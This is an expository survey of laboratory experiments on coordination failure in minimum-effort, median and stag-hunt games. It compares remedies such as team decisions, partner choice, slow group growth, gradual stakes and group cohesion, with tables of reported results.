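In the contests between groups, teammates could talk but each still chose their own effort. A committee or work crew often has to agree on one decision, and the result depends on what other committees or crews decide. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) studied this in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* by replacing each player in a coordination game with a team of three. In experiments with 1,101 participants, teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2008), which had 825 participants.

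### Five teams instead of five people

Five players stayed together for 20 rounds. In one condition each player was a single person, and in the other each player was a team of three. Team members chatted on their computers before every round, then each entered the team's number. If the three entries differed, they could chat and try once more. A team that still disagreed earned nothing in that round, but this happened in only three of 3,900 decisions.

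Each team member earned the full amount in the payoff table, so people had the same monetary incentives in a team as alone. As feedback, players saw only their own pay and the group's minimum or median.

Team members could chat among themselves, but teams could not send messages to one another. A team therefore heard nothing from the players whose choices it was unsure about, whereas Blume and Ortmann's nine players exchanged messages with each other.

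The experiment used six games:

- **1990 game:** the original minimum-effort game, with payoffs in points worth half a cent.
- **Harsh minimum:** the same game, except that anyone who chooses more than the minimum earns nothing.
- **Median game:** the main version from 1991.
- **Harsh median:** the 1991 variant in which any choice off the median pays nothing.
- **Flat median:** the 1991 variant in which all seven equilibria pay the same, here 70 points.
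- **Continental divide:** players choose from 1 to 14, and everyone choosing 3 (60 points each) or 12 (112 points each) is an equilibrium. If players keep adjusting to the last median, a group that starts with a median of 7 or less drifts to 3, and one that starts at 8 or more drifts to 12.

### Where teams did better

Each cell gives the average for individuals, then for teams.

| Game | First-round choice | Choice, all rounds | Minimum or median, all rounds | Points per person per round |
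|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 game | 5.98 / 6.53 | 4.56 / 6.09 | 3.91 / 5.79 | 92.6 / 114.9 |
| Harsh minimum | 5.37 / 6.37 | 1.97 / 3.70 | 1.30 / 3.42 | 53.1 / 85.0 |
| Median game | 5.67 / 6.17 | 6.57 / 6.94 | 6.63 / 6.97 | 124.8 / 129.3 |
| Harsh median | 5.33 / 6.43 | 6.04 / 6.95 | 5.99 / 6.98 | 103.3 / 127.1 |
| Flat median | 4.43 / 4.40 | 4.07 / 4.03 | 4.00 / 4.00 | 68.5 / 69.6 |
| Continental divide | 7.90 / 11.03 | 9.80 / 12.63 | 9.85 / 12.77 | 93.2 / 114.2 |

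Teams earned about 20% more per person across the six games, and the difference was significant in every game except the flat median. Their first choices were also significantly higher in four games, before they had any experience to learn from.

The gain was largest in the harsh minimum game, at 60%. Individuals averaged 53 points, although always choosing 1 would have guaranteed them 70. Trying to recover is very risky in this game. If everyone is at 1, a player who moves up to 2 earns 80 if the other four do the same and nothing otherwise, so the chance that they all move up must be 87.5% for the player to break even, compared with 50% in the 1990 game. About two thirds of the teams' advantage came from a higher minimum and the rest from fewer players choosing above it. But there were only six groups in each condition, and the difference in the minimum was not significant.

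In the median game, teams earned only 4% more than individuals, but individuals already earned 124.8 of a possible 130 points. In the flat median game, individuals earned 68.5 of a possible 70. Feri and colleagues stress that the gap between teams and individuals disappeared in this game, the only one where no equilibrium paid more than another. That fits the idea that teams care more about the efficient outcome, but no kind of improvement could have raised earnings much in that game.

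The first round mattered most in the continental divide game. Individuals opened at 7.90 on average, close to the point below which groups start drifting down toward 3, while teams opened well above that point. The individuals' average median of 9.85 suggests that some of their groups drifted down to 3.

Teams also showed less miscoordination, a term Feri and colleagues use for missing the group's minimum or median, not for settling on a poor equilibrium.

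| Game | Average distance from the minimum or median, individuals / teams | Rounds in which all five players matched, individuals / teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 game | 0.65 / 0.30 | 41% / 69% |
| Harsh minimum | 0.39 / 0.29 | 42% / 77% |
| Median game | 0.14 / 0.06 | 75% / 89% |
| Harsh median | 0.25 / 0.03 | 61% / 92% |
| Flat median | 0.12 / 0.04 | 75% / 91% |
| Continental divide | 0.84 / 0.51 | 4% / 4% |

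In the published version of *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points* (Sitzia and Zheng, 2019), teams had this advantage only when there were five players and more than two options. With fewer players and options, there are fewer ways for the players' choices to fail to match.

Feri and colleagues suggest that a firm could use teams to reduce the number of players who have to coordinate. Fifteen people in five teams did far better in the 1990 game than the original groups of 14 to 16, which all fell to 1. But this part of the experiment took place in Cologne, where individuals also did much better than most earlier groups of similar size. The experiment had no condition in which fifteen people in Cologne each chose alone, so we can't tell how much a firm would gain by grouping them.

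### How three opinions become one number

Teams might choose differently from individuals even if talking changed nobody's mind, because they have to combine three opinions. Suppose 80% of people would choose 7 if they played alone. The probability that five individuals all choose 7 is then 33%. If each player is instead a team that follows its majority, the probability that all five teams choose 7 rises to 58%. It is 96% if a team chooses 7 whenever at least one member favors it, and 4% if a team chooses 7 only when all three members do.

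Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson studied a stag hunt between two-person teams whose members could not talk. As Feri and colleagues describe it, teams did better than individuals when one member's vote was enough for the team to take the risky action, and worse when both members had to vote for it.

Majority voting alone probably can't explain the results in Cologne and Innsbruck. If team members start with the same preferences as people who play alone, and each team takes the middle one of its three numbers, the team's expected choice can be at most 0.58 higher than an individual's in a game with seven numbers, and 1.25 higher in one with fourteen, however those preferences are distributed. Teams' first-round choices were higher than individuals' by 1.00 in the harsh minimum game, 1.10 in the harsh median game and 3.13 in the continental divide game. Sampling error could account for some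 of the excess, but 3.13 is far above the limit. The rule could explain the smaller differences in the other two games where teams opened higher.

Discussion may help people understand the game better. In *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) review evidence that groups do especially well on problems where members recognize the right answer once somebody says it. A team member can easily show from the payoff table that teams earn the most if they all choose 7, but it is harder to show that the other four teams will choose it.

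Sitzia and Zheng provide some support for this explanation. They compared individuals with two-person groups in games where players earn money by picking the same item. In one game, players saw a disc with two black sectors and three white ones, and had to notice that the white sector between the two black ones was the only unique sector. Groups did better than individuals in this game and in simpler ones where everyone's interests were the same. Every successful match in these games paid the same, so a stronger preference for the efficient equilibrium can't explain the groups' advantage. When players preferred different matches, groups did better in only one game, and only when the conflict was small.

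Feri and colleagues favour the explanation that teams put more weight on money. They cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which people shifted towards choices that were profitable for their group just because they had become members of it. Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* that groups follow standard game-theoretic predictions more closely than individuals do. But standard theory does not single out any of the equilibria, so following it would not by itself lead teams to choose 7.

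Another possibility is group polarization, which Kugler and colleagues describe as the tendency of discussion to strengthen the view members already lean towards. Most people opened with fairly high numbers in these games, so discussion could have pushed teams' choices higher. In a game where people started out cautious, polarization would make teams more cautious than individuals.

### What the learning estimates explain

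To compare how teams and individuals learned, Feri and colleagues used the experience-weighted attraction model that Brandts and Cooper had tried on their turnaround data. The model updates a player's score A for each number j after every round t:

A_j(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × A_j(t − 1) + w × (payoff of j)] ÷ N(t)

N(t) = φ × (1 − κ) × N(t − 1) + 1

The weight w is 1 for the number the player chose and δ for all the others, so a high δ means players pay close attention to what they could have earned with the other numbers. A low φ means they quickly discount old scores. N is the weight they give to past experience. The chance of choosing number j is proportional to e^(λA_j), so players with a high λ choose the number with the best score more reliably.

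| Game | λ as published, individuals / teams | λ on a common scale, individuals / teams | δ, individuals / teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 game | 11.6 / 13.5 | 11.6 / 13.5 | 0.68 / 0.77 |
| Harsh minimum | 1.5 / 8.5 | 8.2 / 8.5 | 0.45 / 0.48 |
| Median game | 4.7 / 14.7 | 11 / 54 | 0.70 / 0.94 |
| Harsh median | 1.5 / 3.1 | 7.1 / 6.4 | 0.27 / 0.91 |
| Flat median | 8.2 / 13.6 | 12 / 69 | 0.13 / 0.91 |
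| Continental divide | 3.9 / 5.7 | 9.6 / 20 | 0.71 / 0.85 |

Feri and colleagues emphasize that teams had a higher λ and a higher δ in all six games. The differences in λ were all significant, though only at the 10% level in the 1990 game and the flat median game. Four of the six differences in δ were significant.

However, the published values of λ are not always comparable, because scores behave like averages when κ is 0 but are running totals when κ is 1 and can grow several times larger. In the harsh minimum game, the estimated κ was 0 for teams and 1 for individuals. The third column roughly corrects for this by multiplying λ by the score a number would reach if it earned one point every round. The gap between teams and individuals then almost disappears in the harsh minimum game and reverses slightly in the harsh median game, although teams still have a clearly higher λ in three other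 games.

A high λ and δ also explain why teams settle quickly, but they explain less well why teams settle on a high number. Suppose the minimum in the 1990 game was 4. Choosing 4 then earns 100 points and choosing 7 earns 70, so a player who pays close attention to these payoffs moves towards 4. Teams would therefore hold on to a bad minimum as well as a good one.

The level a group settles on depends heavily on where it starts, and the model does not explain the starting point. Feri and colleagues calculated the starting scores from first-round results, separately for teams and individuals, so the teams' more hopeful opening choices are an input to the model.

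They also describe individuals as quicker to give up after a failed attempt. The estimates of φ seem to contradict this, because teams discounted old scores faster in both minimum-effort games, but teams also gave their starting scores more weight. In the 1990 game, starting scores made up about 73% of a team's score for its chosen number after the first round, compared with 56% for an individual, so one bad result would have changed a team's mind less. Kugler and colleagues report that groups were also more likely than individuals to keep putting money into a failing project. Such persistence is costly in investment, but it could help players who are waiting for others to raise their effort.

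Because three people must enter the same number, teams may also make fewer of the downward errors that cause coordination failure in large groups in Weber's model. Fewer such errors could raise λ even if players learn in the same way.

### Whether teams trust other teams

Feri and colleagues did not ask players for predictions, so it is unclear whether teams choose high numbers because they expect other teams to be more reliable than individuals. Research on the prisoner's dilemma suggests that teams expect the opposite. Kugler and colleagues report that groups defect more often than individuals, partly because they expect other groups to be greedy, and that messages between groups are less credible. But in the minimum-effort game a greedy team gains nothing by letting the others down, so expecting self-interest could even make a team more confident that the others will choose 7.

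The clearest contrary result comes from *Team versus individual behavior in the minimum effort coordination game* (Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and So, 2015). Its groups also had five players, but each team had two people. When the same five teams stayed together, they did at least as well as individuals, and a public recommendation or a bonus worked about as well for both. When the groups changed every round, coordination was far harder for teams than for individuals, and teams failed to coordinate in most cases.

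Changing partners put teams at a large disadvantage, so understanding the payoffs or caring more about the efficient outcome probably do not fully explain why teams did better with fixed partners. Teams may be better at seeing that patience is worthwhile when they will meet the same players again. They may also distrust unfamiliar teams, or discussion may have made cautious people more cautious. Team size could matter too, because a team of two has no majority to overrule a pessimist.

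### Separating talk from shared responsibility

In Feri and colleagues' experiment, team members discussed the game and shared responsibility for a choice that set the pay of all three, while individual players did neither. Two further conditions would separate the effect of discussion from that of shared responsibility.

| | No discussion | Discussion in threes before each round |
|---|---|---|
| Each person chooses and earns alone | Feri and colleagues' individuals | Discussion without shared responsibility |
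| One number decides the pay of three people | Shared responsibility without discussion | Feri and colleagues' teams |

In the discussion-only condition, people would have to talk with others who are playing in different groups. If they talked with members of their own group, they could exchange promises, and the discussion would become cheap talk between players. In the condition with shared responsibility only, each team member could enter a number privately, and the team would play the middle one. Experimenters could also ask members of talking teams which numbers they prefer before they chat. Comparing the middle number with the team's final choice would show how much discussion changes that choice.

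Other researchers have begun to make such distinctions. *Effort and Performance* compares individuals with groups whose members interact and groups whose members do not, to separate the effort people bring to a group from the effect of interacting. *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?* (Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski, 2022) separates the effect of belonging to a team from that of suggesting an action to a teammate, before teammates exchange any messages.

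Individuals would also need to be given as much time to think as teams. In Feri and colleagues' experiment, team sessions averaged 65 minutes and individual sessions 45. Some of the benefit of discussion might come from having to stop and give a reason before choosing, which a person playing alone could do in writing.

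## Choosing, excluding and adding group members

A team of three can overrule its most cautious member, but the experimenter still picks which other teams it plays with. Outside the laboratory, people can often stop working with someone who holds them back, and groups can decide whom to admit. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) let people choose their partners in a minimum-effort game. Most groups then reached the efficient equilibrium, even with 24 members.

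### A game with optional partners

Students in Maastricht played 30 rounds in fixed groups of 8 or 24. In the ordinary version, everyone played with everyone else. In the other version, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and, at the same time, marked the members they wanted to play with. Two people became partners for that round only if they had both marked each other. Each player then earned, in points worth half a cent:

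(number of partners ÷ number of other members) × (60 + 20 × lowest effort among the player and their partners − 10 × own effort)

A player who has the whole group as partners faces the 1990 payoffs. A player with half as many partners earns half as much for the same efforts, and one with no partners earns nothing. Effort 1 is therefore no longer safe, because it pays 70 points only if everyone still accepts the player who chooses it.

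Choosing partners also makes effort 7 less risky. Suppose Ann and six others in a group of eight choose 7, and the last member chooses 1. In the ordinary game Ann earns 10 points, and she can protect herself only by lowering her own effort. If she can drop the low player, she earns six sevenths of 130, or about 111. Four partners at effort 7 are enough for her to earn more than 70, and in a group of 24 she needs 13. Whatever the group's size, she needs just over half of it to be reliable partners, while in the ordinary game she has to rely on every member. Some risk remains because she chooses her partners before seeing what they do in that round.

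| | 8 players, no choice | 8 players, choice | 24 players, no choice | 24 players, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average effort | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| Lowest effort in the group | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| Points per person per round | 79 | 114 | 62 | 102 |

In Riedl and colleagues' experiments, partner choice raised earnings by 45% in groups of eight and by 64% in groups of 24. Nine of the ten smaller groups with partner choice reached a minimum effort of 7 within ten rounds, with all members playing with one another. Of the eight smaller groups without it, three held effort at 7 for a while, but four sank towards 1. In the large groups without partner choice, the minimum was 1 in every round, and people earned less than the 70 points they would have earned by always choosing 1.

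The difference between the two kinds of large group is significant at the 10% level, the strictest level possible with only three groups of each kind. It is also so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Standard theory gave no reason to expect this. Letting players choose their partners adds a huge number of equilibria, since any division into separate groups is stable if the members of each group choose the same effort. Riedl and colleagues also used a model in which players occasionally make mistakes, much like Riechmann's. It predicted that in the long run everyone would play with everyone at effort 1, with or without partner choice.

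### Dropping partners and taking them back

In the first round, 88% of possible pairs in the large groups were partners. By round 3 this had fallen to 59%, because players were dropping people who had chosen low efforts. It then rose steadily and stayed at 97% or more from round 11. Over the same period, the share of players choosing 7 rose from 65% to nearly 99%. The groups of eight followed a similar path with a smaller dip.

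In the groups of eight, Riedl and colleagues tracked every pair of players from one round to the next. Players almost never dropped someone whose last effort was at least as high as their own (0.6% of cases). They dropped someone whose effort was lower 24% of the time, and 39% of the time if that person had the lowest effort among their partners.

Among players dropped by a partner who had chosen a higher effort, between 72% and 81% raised their effort, and nearly all kept asking the same partner to take them back. Players who lost a partner despite choosing at least as high an effort as that partner mostly left their effort unchanged.

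Low players might have raised their effort even if nobody had dropped them, because they had seen that most of the group was choosing 7. Too few low players escaped being dropped to allow a comparison. However, players in the ordinary game also saw everyone's past choices, and effort in the large groups still collapsed within a few rounds.

Dropping a partner lowered the player's own earnings in that round 52% of the time. This can happen, for example, when another partner has chosen an equally low effort, so the player loses a partner without raising the minimum. Players who accept such a loss may expect the dropped partner to come back with a higher effort, or may want to punish them.

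The groups succeeded because their members raised their effort, not because they excluded members who chose low effort. By the end, nearly everyone was playing with everyone. One player in a large group was an exception and repeatedly went back to low effort. On average, 5 of the 23 other members offered to play with this person in a round, while each of the others received about 21 offers.

Players could check the past efforts of people who were not their partners. Without that information, someone who had been working hard since losing their partners could not have proved it. Riedl and colleagues suggest testing a version in which players see only their own partners' choices.

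They also note that people can't always drop one person at a time. Someone with a bad neighbour may have to move house and leave the good neighbours too. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied a minimum-effort game in which people could leave their group and groups could merge, in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*. Large, efficient groups prevailed in most of their communities. Small groups first established a norm of full effort, along with trust that an occasional dip in effort would not cause a panic. People who at first doubted the norm came to follow it. Larger groups could also earn more in this game, so successful groups had a reason to grow that players in the 1990 game lacked.

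### A manager who can replace workers

In *Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion*, Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2018) added to the minimum-effort game a manager who could replace some of the workers at a cost. They found that fear of exclusion strongly encouraged workers to cooperate.

Kopányi-Peuker (2013), in *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, described the design at an early stage. Six workers produced output while three unemployed participants waited, and the manager benefited from the output without working. Some managers could fire workers in every round, some only once every three rounds and some never. Some saw each worker's true effort, and others saw only a noisy signal of it. Varying the length of contracts tests whether the threat of being fired has to be permanent, and the title of the published paper suggests that a permanent threat helps.

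A manager's power to fire workers can raise a group's minimum effort in two ways. Workers may choose higher effort because they fear being fired, or the manager may replace cautious workers with bolder ones. If effort rises even though managers rarely fire anyone, fear is the better explanation.

### Growing a large group from a pair

A group can also avoid failure by starting small. Two people who play the usual game together repeatedly coordinate easily, but groups of twelve almost always fail, so Weber had pairs coordinate first and then added people one at a time. He subtracted 40 cents from every payoff used in the 1990 study. This left the incentives unchanged, but a player who chose 7 when the minimum was 1 would lose 30 cents.

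Each session had twelve students and lasted 22 rounds. Only two played for the first five or six rounds. The others then joined on a schedule that everyone had seen in advance, nearly always one at a time, until all twelve were playing. In nine sessions, those waiting sat in the room and saw the minimum after each round. In three others, they waited elsewhere and knew nothing of the group's past when they joined. Five control groups started with all twelve players.

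| | Sessions | Minimums in the first round with 12 players | Minimums in the fourth round with 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown, newcomers knew the history | 9 | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grown, newcomers did not know it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Started with 12 | 5 | 4 or lower | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers kept a minimum of 7 as they grew to twelve members, and two more kept minimums of 5 and 3. All five controls eventually fell to 1. The advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because neither comparison with the informed groups is significant at the 5% level, even in one-sided tests, if each session counts as one observation. But no group of this size had been known to coordinate on 7 before.

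Slow growth helps because it limits how many people a player has to worry about at once. In a new group of twelve, choosing 7 rather than 1 is worthwhile only if a player is about 94% confident that each of the other eleven will choose 7. When an established group of eleven adds a twelfth member, a player who is 99% sure of each of the ten others needs only about 55% confidence in the newcomer.

Newcomers also have to trust the group. When they didn't know the group's history, at least six of the ten newcomers in each session chose less than 7 in their first round. The minimum choice had fallen below 7 by the time these groups had four members, and to 1 by the time they had eight.

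Growth remained risky even with informed newcomers. Across all the grown groups, 24 of the 34 drops in the minimum came in a round when somebody joined. In one session, people learned from precedent to expect the minimum to fall by one whenever the group grew, and several lowered their choices in anticipation, which kept pushing the minimum down.

People in charge of a group's growth may not see the danger of growing too fast. Weber describes a further experiment in which a participant acting as manager chose how quickly to add people. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with groups of twelve at minimums of 6 and 7.

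### Newcomers from failing groups

The newcomers in Weber's experiment had not played before, but a new colleague may come from a group in which low effort was normal. Salmon and Weber (2017), in *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*, created one efficient group and one inefficient group, then let people move from the inefficient group to the efficient one. In some sessions anyone could move, in others only one person could enter per round, and in others people had to pass an entry exam.

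Both restrictions helped the group stay efficient, but Salmon and Weber conclude that they did so for different reasons. A limit on numbers does not select among applicants, so it must work by changing how people behave when newcomers arrive, much as in Weber's grown groups. An exam can keep out people who would choose low effort, but applicants can also learn from it what the group expects, and existing members can feel more confident about anyone who passes.

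Slow entry also helps when newcomers can gain by letting others contribute, as in the public-good game that Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) used in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*. Both existing members and newcomers cooperated more and earned more when the group grew slowly.

### Raising the stakes in steps

A leader who can't change the size of a group may be able to start it on an easier task. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, had students in Beijing play in fixed groups of four for twelve rounds. In each round, they had 20 points and could contribute either a set stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice their stake. Otherwise, those who contributed lost their stake.

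The stake followed one of three paths:

- **Big Bang:** 14 points in every round.
- **Semi-Gradualism:** 2 points for six rounds, then 14.
- **Gradualism:** 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 points, then 14 for the last six rounds.

In two of the 18 sessions, the highest stake was 12 instead of 14. Players did not know the later stakes, and after each round they learned only whether all four had contributed.

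| | Big Bang | Semi-Gradualism | Gradualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| All four contributed in round 7 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| All four contributed in round 12 | 17% | 33% | 61% |

The size of the stake should not matter to someone who cares only about average earnings, because contributing breaks even at every stake if there is a 50% chance that all three other members contribute (about 79% for each, if they choose independently). But in the first round, over 90% of people contributed when the stake was 2, and only 60% did when it was 14. If people choose independently, all four contribute about 66% of the time at a 90% contribution rate, but only 13% of the time at a 60% rate.

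Over two thirds of the groups that started with a stake of 2 points succeeded immediately, and most kept succeeding while the stake stayed low or rose slowly. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of people contributing fell by only 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40. On average over the last six rounds, groups whose stake rose slowly did significantly better than groups that started at 14. They also did better than the groups that faced the jump, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

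Ye and colleagues explain these results by what players expect of one another. A group that has just succeeded at 10 points has good reason to expect success at 12, but a group that has just succeeded at 2 has less reason to expect success at 14. In a small follow-up with 24 people, players' decisions generally matched their stated expectations, and they revised those expectations after each result. However, players may have stated expectations that justified decisions they had already made.

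Gradual steps seem to help groups keep succeeding but not recover from failure. Groups that failed in one round rarely succeeded in the next, even on the gradual path. Ye and colleagues also cite a public goods experiment by Offerman and van der Veen, who used a subsidy to try to revive cooperation after it had failed. A large subsidy worked better when it came all at once than when it rose gradually. This fits the turnaround experiments, where a failed group needed a clear signal to get several members to try again together.

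### Groups of friends

These experiments changed how strangers came together, but Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, tested whether it matters how close people already are. They asked students in Nottingham to come with three friends, kept 47 of the resulting groups of four together, and split up the others to form 18 groups of people who mostly didn't know each other. All the groups then played eight rounds of the turnaround game with a bonus rate of 6. Players chose efforts from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 40, and saw only the group's minimum after each round.

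After the game, each person privately rated how close they felt to each of the others. They chose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and said to what extent they would use the word "we" to describe themselves and the other person. The average of the two answers gives a score from 1 to 7. A group's cohesion is the average of the lowest score that each member gave.

By the last round, 16 of the 18 split-up groups had a minimum of 1. Across all 65 groups, each extra point of cohesion was associated with a minimum about half a level higher. An independent laboratory in Birmingham then ran a preregistered replication with 276 students and found a similar relationship of 0.4 levels per point.

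Gächter and colleagues estimate from both studies that a group with the lowest possible cohesion has about a 93% chance of ending at the lowest effort, while a group with the highest possible cohesion has less than a 12% chance. The second figure is an extrapolation, at least for Nottingham, where no group scored above 5.5 for cohesion. Even in the most cohesive groups of the two studies, average effort fell from nearly 4 to about 3 over the eight rounds.

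Gächter and colleagues also tested whether people felt closer because their group had done well. They had another 172 students rate one another a week before the game and again after it. The ratings barely changed, and the earlier ones also predicted effort. Similarity did not explain the results either. Friends tended to resemble each other in age, income, religion and other traits, but an index of these similarities no longer predicted effort once the analysis included cohesion.

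Friends might also have planned to share their winnings, which would make high effort much less risky. Suppose all four members choose effort level 1 and one of them moves up to 2. That member would lose 50 points alone, but if the group split all earnings equally, each member would lose only 12.5. Gächter and colleagues measured how much sharing could help by telling groups of strangers how likely the experimenters were to pool the group's earnings.

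| Chance of pooled earnings | Break-even chance that all three others go up | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | close to 1 |
| 50% | 52% | slightly above 1 |
| 80% | 33% | just under 2.5 |
| 100% | 21% | 2.73 |

Guaranteed sharing raised strangers' effort to about the level expected of a group with a cohesion of 5, but a 50% chance of sharing had almost no effect. An informal plan to share among friends is unlikely to be as reliable as the experimenters' guarantee, so it probably explains only part of the difference.

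In Birmingham, players also stated the minimum effort they expected and divided money between themselves and another member, which measured how much they cared about the others' earnings. Gächter and colleagues estimated that expectations alone accounted for 56% of the link between cohesion and effort. Another 27% came from members of cohesive groups caring more about each other, which raised their expectations. These estimates are tentative, partly because players stated their expectations just after choosing an effort and may have adjusted them to match. Chen and Chen instead explained the effect of identity in their artificial groups by how much people cared about one another's earnings.

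The results are correlational, and cohesive groups may differ in unmeasured ways. Friends will also meet again after the experiment and may ask who let them down. But everyone in the study came with friends, so the split-up groups' failure was not due to having more solitary members.

### Picking people who coordinate well

Some people may be better partners than others whoever they play with. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) studied this by pairing over 600 people at random for a series of matches. Each match lasted several rounds. In each round, both players first decided whether to pay for an investment that would increase the pair's "team skill" for the rest of the match. They then played a stag hunt in which each earned the current level of team skill if both took the risky action. An investment therefore paid off only if the pair coordinated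 afterwards.

If an investment costs c and adds b to each player's pay in each of the k remaining rounds, the pair gains from it if 2bk is greater than c. But a player who counts only their own share will invest only if bk is greater than c, and so will stop investing too early. People invested less than was best for the pair. Pairs achieved full efficiency in 43% of matches, and did so more often when investments added more to team skill.

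Before the experiment, Gill and colleagues registered two traits they expected to matter. One was theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think and feel, which they measured by having people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. The other was how readily someone took the risky action in seven earlier stag hunts. Pairs whose average theory of mind was one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to reach full efficiency. The same difference in average stag hunt score went with an increase of about seven points. Scores on a reasoning test had only weak effects.

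The experiment paired people at random, so friendship or mutual selection can't explain these differences. But it did not change anyone's theory of mind, and people who score well may differ in other ways. The observed differences are also modest compared with the effects of partner choice or slow growth.

Selecting members can raise a group's results without changing anybody's behaviour. Suppose half of all people always choose effort 7 and the other half always choose 1. If they are paired at random, about a quarter of the pairs have a minimum of 7. If the people who choose 7 are paired with each other, half of the pairs do. An employer who hires only people who choose 7 gets a minimum of 7 in every pair, but other employers are then left with more of the people who choose 1.

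In the second stage of their experiment, Ye and colleagues tested how far people carried good coordination into new groups. They randomly reassigned everyone to new groups of four and kept the stake at its highest level. In the first round, 86% of the people from the gradual groups contributed, compared with 74% of the rest. Many of their new partners came from groups that had failed, and by the second round the difference had disappeared.

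## How far these experiments can be compared

Most of the remedies helped in at least one experiment. It is harder to say which helps most, or how often groups would fail without any. In his 2003 textbook, Colin Camerer wrote that coordination failure "is common", but Devetag and Ortmann called it "the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it, in their 2006 working paper. In the abstract of the 2007 published version, they conclude only that there are many ways to engineer success.

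### What each side's claim rests on

The view that coordination failure is common goes back to four papers published between 1990 and 1992, two on the minimum-effort and median games and two on the stag hunt. Later experimenters often saw the same collapse in their control groups, some with as few as six players. Devetag and Ortmann do not dispute this, but they argue that many changes to the original designs make groups more efficient, such as lowering the cost of effort, using smaller groups, keeping the same partners together and letting players send messages. They add that most of these changes make the laboratory more like the outside world, where people can usually talk to and watch one another.

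But a list of things that prevent failure does not show how often they are present. Devetag and Ortmann concede that summarising the experiments can hardly settle the question. Researchers would first have to agree on which features of a game matter, and then set them to values measured in real workplaces or markets. The more modest wording of 2007 is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

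The result that Devetag and Ortmann find hardest to reconcile with Camerer's view comes from a 2000 paper by Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio. People in groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in a row. In each round, the experimenters scrambled the labels of the actions and drew a new payoff for the safe action, anywhere from nothing to the amount each player would earn if both took the risk. When the safe action paid more than half of that amount, 65% of choices were risky in the first ten rounds and about 90% in the last ten. When it paid less than half, the share rose from 85% to almost 100%.

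In the 1992 stag hunt, where the safe action always paid 80% of what each player earned if both took the risk, hardly anyone chose the risky action when players could not send messages. Devetag and Ortmann suggest that the changing payoffs in the other experiment kept people from learning a bad habit and made them look for a general rule. Two other features of that experiment probably helped. In about half the rounds, the risky action was also the better choice against a partner equally likely to choose either action, and players knew that they would keep meeting the same seven people.

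### Why the remedies are hard to rank

The experiments on different remedies started from very different situations. The table includes the break-even chance, before any remedy, for raising effort by one step.

| Remedy | Players per group | Break-even chance | Feedback | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from all members | 9 | 50% | Minimum only | None |
| Messages from a manager | 4 | 83% | Minimum only | Usually ten rounds of failure |
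| Teams deciding together | 5 teams | 50% | Minimum only | None |
| Choice of partners | 8 or 24 | 50% | Everyone's effort | None |
| Slow growth | 2, rising to 12 | 50% | Minimum only | Usually success as a pair |
| Groups of friends | 4 | 83% | Minimum only | Friendship outside the laboratory |

Partner choice produced higher effort than managers' messages did, but it was never tested on groups that had already failed to coordinate, and the players choosing partners could see everyone's effort. We can't tell from these results how partner choice would work in a failed firm with a low bonus.

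Even experiments on the same feature often differ in several ways at once. Devetag and Ortmann give this as a major reason why a meta-analysis was not yet possible in 2006. For example, in 2001 Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin gave players 101 effort levels instead of seven and about twice as many rounds. Groups drifted towards the efficient outcome, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the smaller steps or the extra rounds caused this.

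Matching can also affect behaviour before players have learned anything from playing. Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton had some people play a stag hunt with the same partner throughout and others with a new partner each round. In the first round, 60% of those who kept the same partner made the risky choice, compared with 30% of the others. A first-round difference between two studies may therefore come from what players expect of later rounds.

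The players also differ between experiments. Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann found that groups in Denmark could reach high effort even when they were large, and did so more often when more of their members were Danish. They attribute this to high trust in Danish society. But most of the groups that Gärtner and colleagues studied in Copenhagen failed in a game where effort was relatively expensive, so any advantage Danish players have does not seem to hold for all payoffs.

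### The same choices under two payoff tables

The game in *Leading to Efficient Coordination* (Feri, Gantner and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the payoffs matter. (Feri also worked on the separate team experiments in Cologne and Innsbruck.) Four players each chose an effort from 110 to 170. Each earned a fixed amount plus the lowest effort in the group, minus 0.5 points per unit of their own effort in some rounds and 0.1 in others. The table shows how a change in effort would affect average pay.

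| Change in the group's effort | Cost of 0.5 | Cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes from 110 to 170 | +30 points | +54 points |
| Minimum rises by 10, average effort by 30 | −5 points | +7 points |

In the first row, the same perfect recovery is worth almost twice as much when effort is cheap. In the second, the same choices lower players' earnings at one effort cost and raise them at the other. Reporting only the minimum would make both groups look equally successful.

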